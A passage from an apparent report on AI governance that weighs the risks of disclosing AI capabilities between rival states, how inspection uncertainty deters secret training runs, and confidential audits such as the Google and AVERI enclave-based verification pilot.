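Convincingly disclosing an overwhelming lead is also dangerous because it would end rivals' belief that they can still win. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without serious risk of war only if its adversaries hold that belief, don't grasp what is at stake, or don't know about the project. After such a disclosure, a rival might choose sabotage over a race it expects to lose.

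Disclosing weakness has the opposite problem. If a country discloses a chip inventory showing that it has very few advanced chips, its rival may conclude that a short sprint might settle the contest. The rival also learns where the chips are. Hiding them would be worse for trust, but a government that expects sabotage may reasonably care more about protecting its data centres.

Openness can also remove uncertainty that was deterring a violation. Suppose a developer would gain 3 from a secret training run if it went unnoticed and lose 3 if inspectors caught it. The developer thinks the chance of getting caught is between 30 and 70 per cent. A maxmin developer plans for 70 per cent and obeys. If the inspectors then publish a report showing that they catch only 30 per cent of violations, the developer cheats.

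This is a problem because the rival party to the agreement needs the same report before it will trust a clean result. Inspectors can partly solve it by publishing the rules and penalties but choosing sites at random and without notice. In the Purdue game, when there was little monitoring, drivers were more careful if its locations were hidden. An inspectorate with plenty of staff has less reason for secrecy and might do better to say how thorough it is.

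### Telling the public or telling an auditor

A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by showing its secrets to an outsider who reports only the conclusion. If a rival's decision depends on whether its highest estimate is above some level, the rival may need only a trustworthy yes or no. In the inspection example, an auditor that cut the highest chance of a damaging leak from 6 to 3 per cent per visit would let even a maxmin host accept the nine inspections that its rival wanted.

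Google and AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tried out verification technology on a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the intended design. The test runs inside a protected part of a computer, called an enclave, and starts only after both parties approve it and decide who will see the result. In the trial, the protection added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost.

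The pilot fell short of the design in ways that would matter to a suspicious government. The system still contained some proprietary Google code that AVERI could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system that ran inside the enclave. Google's own services also signed and checked the report meant to prove the enclave was genuine. AVERI knew about the remaining code and accepted it because it was testing a method with a willing partner, but a Chinese inspector examining an American military model presumably would not.

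Public disclosure has the advantage that anyone can challenge it. Within days of OpenAI's post, outsiders had recalculated the trend, proposed a more mundane explanation for it and asked whether the shape of the curve was a measurement error. Outsiders cannot scrutinize an auditor's confidential finding in this way. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic could not weigh most of the best evidence themselves, so they had to decide how far to trust METR.

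The choice of auditor therefore matters as much as the technology. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such audits could reassure American competitors about one another. But Beijing has little reason to believe an American auditor's favorable report on an American company, which is why Daley's secretariat answers to both governments.

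Confidential audits also put pressure on companies that refuse them. Once several developers have clean reports, a rival will wonder what the others are hiding, just as silence about arsenals came to look like weakness in Sobel's example. A company might refuse because it has crossed a limit, is further behind than investors think, or doesn't trust the auditor with its secrets. A rival that plans for the worst will assume the company has crossed the limit.
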